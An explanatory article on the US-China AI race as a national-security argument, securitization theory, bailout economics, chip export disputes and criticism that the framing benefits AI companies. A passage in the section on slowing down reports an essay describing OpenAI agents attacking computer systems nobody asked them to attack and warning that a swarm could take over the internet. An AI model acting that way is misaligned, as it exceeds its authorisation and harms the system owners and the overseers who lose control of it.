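# The AI race with China as a national-security argument, and the risk that AI companies become too big to fail

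## What the race framing and "too big to fail" mean

Since about 2017, American officials and technology executives have commonly described AI development as a race between the United States and China that one of them must win. "Too big to fail" is an older phrase, mostly from banking, for a company whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to prevent it. Some critics of the AI industry now argue that talk of a race is giving AI companies the kind of unwritten public guarantee that large banks had in 2008.

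The argument has several steps. A contest for national survival makes certain companies look indispensable, above all frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general AI models. Government then favours those companies with money, contracts or lighter rules. Lenders and investors assume that Washington would not let them fail, so they supply more capital on easier terms than the business alone would justify. The companies grow and borrow more, which makes a rescue harder to refuse. Every step is open to doubt, and people who accept one may reject the next. Someone can regard China as a dangerous rival and still think any single AI company is replaceable. Investors may also be putting money into AI simply because they expect large profits.

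### The race framing

A race needs a finish line, which ordinary competition lacks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing but explains the logic behind it, notes in a footnote that "there is no GDP race", because no level of national income ends the contest. For AI, the paper identifies the finish line as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could lastingly dominate all rivals. The expected route to it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

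Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other country is already racing or probably will. The choice then looks like a prisoner's dilemma, which they illustrate with payoffs that only rank the outcomes. If both countries hold back, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), even though both would be better off holding back than racing each other. Anyone who accepts this picture will see a safety rule that delays development by six months as helping the rival.

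Officials in the second Trump administration, several of whom doubt that AGI is near, often mean a diffusion race, which is won by the country whose chips, models and standards the world adopts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the framing, quotes David Sacks saying as White House AI adviser that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By the footnote's standard this is hardly a race, since market share can shift back. The two versions can also support opposite policies. People who fear losing a race to AGI want to keep advanced chips out of China, but those who care about diffusion may want to sell it some so that its developers stay dependent on American products.

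*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system. They also agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

The race framing goes further than saying that AI matters to national security. It also assumes that someone will reach a finish line first and gain a permanent advantage. A person can accept that AI has military as well as civilian uses and can help with cyberattacks and spying, and can favour export controls or larger military purchases, without making that assumption. Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition and its risks are real but arguing that the idea of a finish line and a permanent advantage deserves closer examination.

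The race framing is recent. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan whose most noticed goal, according to Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), was to make the country the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once, according to Transformer. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. On July 23, 2025 the Trump White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins, according to Asia Times, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

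### Securitization

In political science, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The term is unrelated to the financial practice of bundling loans into tradable securities. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes. Someone with authority declares that the existence of something worth protecting, usually the state, is under threat. If the relevant audience agrees, measures it would normally reject become legitimate. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

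"The United States would gain from a strong AI industry" is an ordinary political claim. People can ask how large the gain is, who receives it and what else the money could buy. A securitized version would be "Unless the United States stays ahead of China in AI, it may not survive as a free country." Asking the same questions about this version sounds like dithering. Real examples vary in strength. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Donald Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, but he doesn't say the country's survival depends on it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a widely read 2024 essay, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

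*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with policy documents and distinguishes "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI cold war" and "AI arms race". In their view, only the second pair presents the other country as an outside threat serious enough to call for exceptional measures. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the Action Plan uses the milder wording but attaches security language to it.

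A threat can be real and still be securitized. Some critics of the theory's originators think climate change ought to be securitized because the danger warrants an emergency response. Calling a claim about China a securitizing move therefore describes its effect on the policy debate, not whether it is true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the effect in AI policy as turning choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

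Whether a security argument succeeds also depends on whose agreement is needed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the scholarship, gives the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, and that formal mandate was enough. By the same reasoning, the race framing can direct public money even if American voters don't believe in an AI race, provided that Congress and the agencies act on it.

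### Too big to fail and its relatives

A company is called too big to fail when people expect the government to rescue it because its collapse would do too much damage. In March 2008, officials feared that a disorderly collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns would set off a financial crisis, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took on most of the risk to get JPMorgan Chase to buy it. Governments dislike this expectation and usually deny it. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1990 that a system in which commercial banks can be too big to fail "is not good policy". The government had just declined to save Drexel Burnham Lambert, a major securities firm.

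A company has an implicit guarantee when lenders and investors believe the government would rescue it, even though no law promises that. The mortgage company Fannie Mae is the classic case. Congress's audit office observed in 1991 that the government had no legal duty to protect the creditors of such federally sponsored enterprises, yet those creditors behaved like insured depositors. In 2008 the government did step in and take over Fannie Mae.

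Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. American savings and loan institutions arguably showed it in the 1980s, when they kept making risky bets assuming that Washington would have to bail them out. Contagion is the spread of one company's failure to others through debts, shared assets or panic, as when the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 turned markets against the insurer AIG almost immediately. Fear of contagion gives a government reason to rescue a failing company, but moral hazard is a reason to refuse. *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (Casey and Posner, 2015) lists both moral hazard and the wider economic damage from a failure among the major considerations in any bailout.

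The legal scholar Cheryl Block defined a bailout as government assistance specifically intended to help an enterprise in financial distress and prevent its failure. Her paper *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block 1992) distinguishes two kinds. An overt bailout is explicit and usually takes the form of direct aid, a loan or a loan guarantee. A covert bailout helps the company less visibly, through measures such as a special tax break, relief from a costly regulation, a tariff or quota against foreign competitors, or permission for a merger that antitrust law would normally forbid. Her examples include a 1981 law that gave the distressed steel industry more time to meet air-pollution standards. A change in tax rules the same year let loss-making companies sell their equipment, lease it straight back and share in tax deductions they could not have used themselves. Chrysler reported $68.3 million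 in gains from such deals over three years.

A bailout can end up costing the government nothing. Chrysler repaid its federally guaranteed loans early, and the government made $311.1 million by selling stock warrants it had taken as protection. Block's *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* still counts the episode as a bailout because the public had carried a risk that commercial lenders would not accept. Congress promised to end bailouts in its 2010 financial reform, but Block argued that future interventions were inevitable if conditions became bad enough, and that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress ended overt ones.

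By this definition, much of what government does for AI companies is not a bailout. A tax credit for building data centres is a subsidy when healthy companies receive it. The same goes for regulatory forbearance, in which government declines to make, apply or enforce rules that it could, and for preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law. These measures become covert bailouts only when their purpose is to keep a failing company alive. A backstop, a public promise to cover losses if private financing fails, is closer to a bailout because it commits government before any distress appears. Criticism of the race framing mostly concerns this earlier stage, when nobody has asked for a rescue but lenders may already be counting on one.

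### Which kind of harm

*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Matthew Scherer that opposes rescuing the AI industry, says that requests for a rescue tend to combine two arguments. The first is that the company is so important that its failure would hurt everyone, either directly or by contagion. The second is that the company deserves to be rescued, usually because it is basically sound and only short of cash, or because an outside shock caused its problems. Airlines blamed such a shock after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with some justification, although several had been struggling for years.

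"Importance" covers two different harms, damage to the economy and damage to national defence. When Chrysler neared bankruptcy in 1979, the case for helping it rested on the jobs that would disappear, especially in Detroit. The case for rescuing Lockheed in 1971 was about defence. Open Markets Institute calls that perhaps the purest example of a strategic rescue, since nobody argued that the company's bankruptcy would start a panic. The government wanted the nation's largest defence contractor to keep operating, and Congress provided $250 million in loan guarantees. Either harm can occur without the other. A large retailer could fail and put many thousands of people out of work without weakening the armed forces, while the closure of the only maker of some missile part could leave a gap in the country's defences with little effect on the economy.

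The argument about China depends on the second harm. Pointing out that an AI company, unlike a bank, holds no deposits and runs no payment system answers a claim about contagion but not the security claim. The test of the security claim is whether the country would lose an ability that no other American company could supply in time. Bankruptcy does not automatically destroy what a company has built. After Congress refused to save the Penn Central railroad in 1970, it passed laws to salvage the useful assets and set up Amtrak. The security claim also weakens the demand that a company be worthy of rescue, because if national survival is at stake, it hardly matters whether the managers were reckless.

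### The companies

A downturn would not hurt all AI companies equally. Specialist model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have little to fall back on if demand for their models disappoints. Google and Meta also develop models but earn large sums from other businesses. Both are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, which also include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Open Markets Institute puts the planned capital spending of these five at $770 billion for 2026. Their older businesses could absorb heavy losses, though all five companies have increasingly turned to borrowing. Smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, lack that cushion.

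Chipmakers, especially Nvidia, depend on everyone else continuing to buy their chips. For data-centre lenders, the danger is that borrowers will stop paying for buildings and chips that have lost much of their value. Many of these lenders are private credit funds, which operate outside the banking system and lend money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. Meta worked with Morgan Stanley and the private credit firm Blue Owl Capital to raise $30 billion in debt for one data centre through a separate legal entity. Circular financing also ties these groups together. A supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products, so trouble at one soon reaches the other.

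Different versions of the race make different companies look indispensable. In a race to AGI, the model developers seem most important, because losing a few months could decide the outcome. In a diffusion race, Nvidia and the cloud companies seem at least as important, because other countries would have to adopt their products. Neither version gives an obvious reason to protect the lenders, although they could gain a great deal if the government rescued their borrowers.

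## The case for treating AI leadership as a security contest

Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagree about much of AI policy, but Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found support from both parties at a June hearing for keeping the American lead. The security case for doing so has four premises:

1. AI will decide which countries hold military, cyber and economic power.
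2. China's government would use a lead in AI to coerce other countries.
3. The United States can build a lead over China that is large enough to matter.
4. Private companies hold the capability, so the government must help them and avoid slowing them down.

Few people defend all four at length. The fullest statement from a company is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes one future in which democracies are far ahead and another in which China is level with them. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argue for all but the idea that government should avoid slowing the companies down.

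### The premises

Amodei thinks AI will decide national power because it can do almost any kind of thinking work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million inhabitants. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and other tasks. An opponent without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

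Anthropic's paper adds that AI advantages would arrive quickly and compound. A government could deploy a new capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. Its models would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would become a lead in other technologies that matter to defence.

Amodei's numbers are only an illustration, and he assumes that thinking is what limits military power. Armies also need factories and ammunition, which take time to build however clever the planners are. The comparison with swordsmen also leaves out nuclear weapons, which let a weaker country deter a stronger one. But a plainer version of the argument doesn't depend on a country of geniuses. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country fastest to bring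 new technology into its armed forces will win.

Anthropic's account of how Beijing would use an AI lead starts with repression inside China. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI might remove that need. The paper cites facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang, China's export of such technology to other autocracies, and its hacking of foreign companies and governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

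Much of this evidence concerns how the Chinese government treats its own people. The hacking is more relevant to the premise, but stealing a country's secrets is different from forcing it to change its policies. A government that represses its own people may well bully its neighbours once it can, but that is an inference. Specialists also dispute whether Beijing is even trying to reach AGI first.

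The argument that a lead is attainable is mostly about chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's total output of AI computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic puts American models only "several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It attributes the mismatch to smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic thinks the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed these routes. More computing power would let American labs run more experiments and find better algorithms, which would widen the gap further.

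Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reads the same facts differently, as a dilemma about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. Either the export controls worked and DeepSeek did without the best American chips, or DeepSeek got the chips and the controls failed. Anthropic's evidence favours the second explanation. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. This makes tighter enforcement look more worthwhile, but it also shows how hard enforcement is, and the forecast of 12 to 24 months depends on it.

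Anthropic argues that such a lead would give democracies time to set rules and more leverage in safety talks with China. It doesn't claim that the lead would end the contest, and it objects to the word "race" because it suggests "that there is a finish line". However, Amodei's comparison with swordsmen comes close to describing a decisive strategic advantage.

The claim about private companies comes up most often in arguments over what government should do. In the newspaper article *Trump sees the China threat*, Republican congressman Babin (2026) says the race depends on smart policy, not government control. The claim is used to call for both government help, such as the fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI that the National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021, and government restraint. For example, when DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said President Trump had been right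 to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

The demand that the government hold back from regulating AI companies needs more support than the demand that it help them. Anyone who thinks the country's safety depends on a company's models has a reason to make sure the company has enough electricity, but also to check that nobody can steal the models and that they work as intended, even if the checks take time.

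### The cyber and cryptography findings of 2026

Until recently, the claim that AI would decide national power rested largely on forecasts. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government.

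Governments and banks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If only one state knew of a serious weakness in it, that state might be able to read its rivals' communications or pose as someone they trust. So a general-purpose model not built for spying could give its owner an intelligence advantage by finding such a weakness. In this case Washington heard early because the companies are American. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. Anthropic had similarly argued in May that if a Chinese lab had built it first, China's government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. The joint statement's remark that "American labs are not the only research labs" hints at the same worry.

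The finding also shows how much the government now depends on private companies to learn about threats. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices of December 2 that are hard to reconcile. In one, the National Security Agency, acting alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

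It is still unknown how large an advantage the weaknesses would give an attacker, because the companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. Any advantage would also shrink as organizations switch to the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a rival whose models are some months behind might find them before long. Those months could be very valuable to a defender, but they would not give anyone lasting dominance.

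Also on December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A country that could break into another's infrastructure cheaply and often could coerce it without going to war, so the campaigns support the claim that AI affects national power.

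The AI cyberattacks on the U.S. government don't show that states are using AI for such attacks. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the bureau did not identify the attackers. The attackers also didn't need the most advanced AI. The FBI's main example is ARTEX, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) describes as an open-source tool for testing a network's defences that attackers began abusing within weeks of its release in July. People still choose the targets. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried ARTEX after October 8, but a count through late November included 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to researchers. Even so, the episode gives reason to doubt that the most advanced country will keep a monopoly on AI-enabled attacks.

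A lead may be worth more in defence. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their 2025 monthly average. That advantage lasts only if defenders get the strongest models before attackers do, and then install the fixes.

### Keeping chips from China

The *Foreign Affairs* article *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean. Supporters of the security case disagree about whether the race is to build AGI or to get AI widely adopted, and they disagree most sharply over chip sales to China.

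Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to stay ahead. The same year, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. The allies would build powerful AI quickly while restricting their rivals' supply of chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and countries that refused would face the allies' superior military.

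Amodei's 2026 version puts less weight on the threat. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, but countries "less naturally aligned" with them could join later if they met the coalition's standards. He thinks people who want to spread American technology worldwide are treating AI as ordinary trade policy, a habit they formed with the internet and telecommunications. He compares AI with nuclear weapons and thinks its effect on geopolitics could be even greater.

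The Biden administration's chip controls followed similar reasoning. Transformer traces them partly to three ideas that became popular among officials, especially after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas make a strong case for controls. If AGI is close, the controls need to work for only a few years, which is too little time for China to build a full chip industry of its own. If it arrives suddenly, even a short Chinese delay could decide the outcome. And if the winner's dominance lasts, securing it is worth any loss in chip sales.

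The argument weakens if AGI takes longer. Each year of controls gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and more time to catch up. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that Chinese chipmakers still cannot produce enough advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory.

### Selling American chips to the world

The diffusion version rests on doubts that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, dismissed the belief that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Without AGI on the horizon, denying China chips for a few years achieves much less, and the greater danger is that other countries will build on Chinese hardware and software. Once a country's companies have trained their staff and written their programs for one supplier's chips, switching is expensive.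 The supplier earns money for its next products and gains some influence over its customers.

Sacks applied this reasoning to China itself. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. In the summer of 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden-era limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and officials from the first Trump administration called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered the country's economic and military edge.

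According to Phenomenal World, Beijing's response set the plan back. Chinese officials took offence at Lutnick's remark and quickly told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A government that foresees dependence can refuse it, though this somewhat hurts its own companies. But Chinese companies still wanted American chips. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they can use remotely without breaking US export law.

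The two groups agree on more than their slogans imply. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than anyone else. Anthropic wants Washington to promote exports of American AI. Both would sell widely to friendly countries. They disagree about whether selling chips to China would do more to make it dependent or to make it powerful.

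By late 2026 many in Congress feared the second outcome. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race "while knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded at the December hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by putting that security at risk. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes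 growing Republican support for tighter controls, even as Trump still backed Huang in public.

### Whether a security contest rules out slowing down

Amodei and Sacks both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about regulation as well as chips. In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for cyber and biological dangers, loss of human control, and the ability to automate AI research that could worsen those risks. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

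In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His view of China had not changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and still asks companies to slow down. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the law outlined in *Part 2* would let the government stop a company from training a model at all.

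This position also assumes that losing control of AI would threaten national security about as much as losing to China, and that the United States can slow down without giving up its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defends the second assumption by arguing that America's real advantage is its roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power, not its research lead of a few months. A leading American lab might have 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, that could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The lab could therefore match Chinese progress with a fraction of its computing power and devote the rest to safety and security, while other American companies kept using AI as widely as before.

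Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled the computing power of all its labs while American companies stayed separate, if export controls broke down, or if the United States misjudged the pace and fell behind. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American labs would also slow China, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. How much it would slow China depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American work.

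An agreement with China would make slowing AI development less risky, and Amodei wants the United States to seek one while keeping its export controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that China would sign anything that left it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States would have to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that bound both sides.

Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by accusing him of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks said companies frightened by their own models were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they already had good reason to be careful, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled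 a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks also assumes that companies' own incentives will keep AI safe enough without binding rules. Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", assumes instead that the danger is a "hoax". Sacks's assumption is more plausible for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A company cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to competitors that don't, which is why Amodei wants a rule that applies to every company.

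## The case that the framing serves the companies more than security

Critics of the race framing claim that the people who promote it most are those who profit from it, and that countries acting on it become less safe. Either claim could be true without the other. A company that makes money from warnings about China might still be right, and following its advice might protect the country. Officials with nothing to gain could sincerely believe in a race and run it in a way that endangers everyone.

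### Who has promoted the framing

*When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes the most detailed case for the first claim. It covers 2017 to 2025 and finds that the framing mostly supported measures that benefit technology companies, with Anthropic as a partial exception. Liu drew on the paper for a history of the framing, published in Transformer, that uses company statements, congressional testimony, advertisements and lobbying campaigns.

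China has remained the rival, but the policy that would supposedly beat it has kept changing. After China published its 2017 AI plan, technology companies cited Chinese competition to resist regulation, and defence contractors cited it to win a larger military role for AI. Under Biden, the emphasis moved to holding China back by restricting chips. Under Trump, it then moved to exports and deregulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

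Mark Zuckerberg gave an early example in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The scandal concerned the misuse of Facebook users' data and had little to do with China, but Zuckerberg warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to proposals to break up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier, he had courted the Chinese government with a publicity stunt in which he jogged around Tiananmen Square.

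AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical account from a research group that studies the power of technology companies, traces the same argument through later disputes. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of House antitrust bills threatened national security. One bill, for instance, would have limited American companies' acquisitions but not those of foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar case, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed federal privacy law could hurt American companies in the race with China. AI Now Institute points out that China was meanwhile writing its own data protection rules and taking tougher antitrust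 action against Alibaba and Tencent.

The government did not always accept the companies' argument. In his 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected "the tolerance of domestic monopolization" as an answer to foreign monopolies. Even the National Security Commission on AI, which did much to spread the race framing, warned that concentrating AI in a few large companies threatened American competitiveness. Someone can therefore believe in the rivalry with China and still want to break up Facebook, so evidence of the rivalry is not enough to show that the country must protect its largest companies.

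In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. This raises a harder question about honesty than Zuckerberg's prediction, which is hard to disprove, because Altman was describing something China had supposedly already done. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's judgement of one company, though the official was better placed than most people to check.

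The framing has also cost some companies money. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report from May 2025 that new export restrictions would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tighter controls. Liu's history shows that companies used the framing, but it is harder to show that this changed policy, because officials worried about China might have made many of the same decisions anyway.

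The critics have connections of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu's article discloses that its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article also lists the foundation among those that appear to have shaped Biden's approach, and says it has close links with Anthropic. These links are a reason to check whether Anthropic is a partial exception.

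### What the companies asked for in March 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on what became its AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) sent five groups of proposals and connected every one of them to China:

- Federal law should override state rules on the security of frontier models, because states can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. Companies that joined a voluntary federal testing scheme would also get protection from liability.
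- AI developers should be free to train models on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers probably have the same material already and are unlikely to respect the copyright.
- Export policy should help American AI spread to as many friendly countries as possible while keeping it from China.
- The government should support the building of data centres and power supplies, because China can quickly marshal money, energy and talent.
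- Federal agencies should adopt AI faster, because China has ambitious targets for its own government.

The connection to China is stronger in some of these than in others. If Chinese labs can train on any book and American labs can't, the Americans have a disadvantage, although that leaves open whether authors, AI companies or taxpayers should pay to remove it. The argument about federal agencies is weaker, because whether an AI model would be useful to an American agency doesn't depend on how many Chinese ministries use one.

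Google asked for much the same relief from state law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the company describing a "global AI competition" and complaining that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". According to American Action Forum, Google also wanted export controls that would not hamper American companies, as well as enough resources for the agency that enforces them. Google rents computing power to customers around the world, so moderate controls would suit it.

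Anthropic (2025) used the language of security just as freely, endorsing the effort to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership". Some of its requests served its own business. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for the government to identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to that work.

Other requests would have burdened Anthropic or its suppliers. It asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models, and argued that developers like itself should have to test for critical security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. It wanted export controls to cover Nvidia's H20 chip. It also wanted to lower the number of advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without review, when the limit was 1,700 chips or about $40 million. After the Action Plan came out, Anthropic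 praised the plan's support for data centres but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers.

It seems fair to call Anthropic a "partial exception". Chip controls mainly cost Nvidia money, and they hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic more than chip controls do, although Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies here too. Still, a company that cared only about its profits could have asked for the protection from liability that OpenAI requested instead of testing.

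Each company's idea of how to beat China suits its own business fairly well. Nvidia thinks America wins by selling chips, while Anthropic, which sells no chips, thinks it wins by withholding them from China. OpenAI, which needs text to train on, thinks copyright is a security problem. This doesn't prove that anyone is lying, but it makes the companies poor guides to which response to China would work best.

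### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Companies had already been making similar arguments in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values and interests by building it.

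Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance worries about security and abuse "against preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Chris Coons, a Democrat, was concerned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

These examples show executives and senators talking alike, but not who influenced whom. Leach quotes examples and does not count how often each idea came up. Coons may have worried about China long before he heard from any AI company. The paper also describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry, but its own numbers don't support this. It counts ten of sixteen participants as industry in one place but gives the total as 21 witnesses in another, which would make industry slightly less than half. It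 also classes Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, though he was a university researcher who had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

In the hearings, executives used China as an example of both too much regulation and too little. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of Deep Media, agreed that "something needs to be done" about AI but cautioned senators against adopting China's regulations. In 2018, Zuckerberg had warned that American companies would lose to Chinese ones that faced fewer restrictions.

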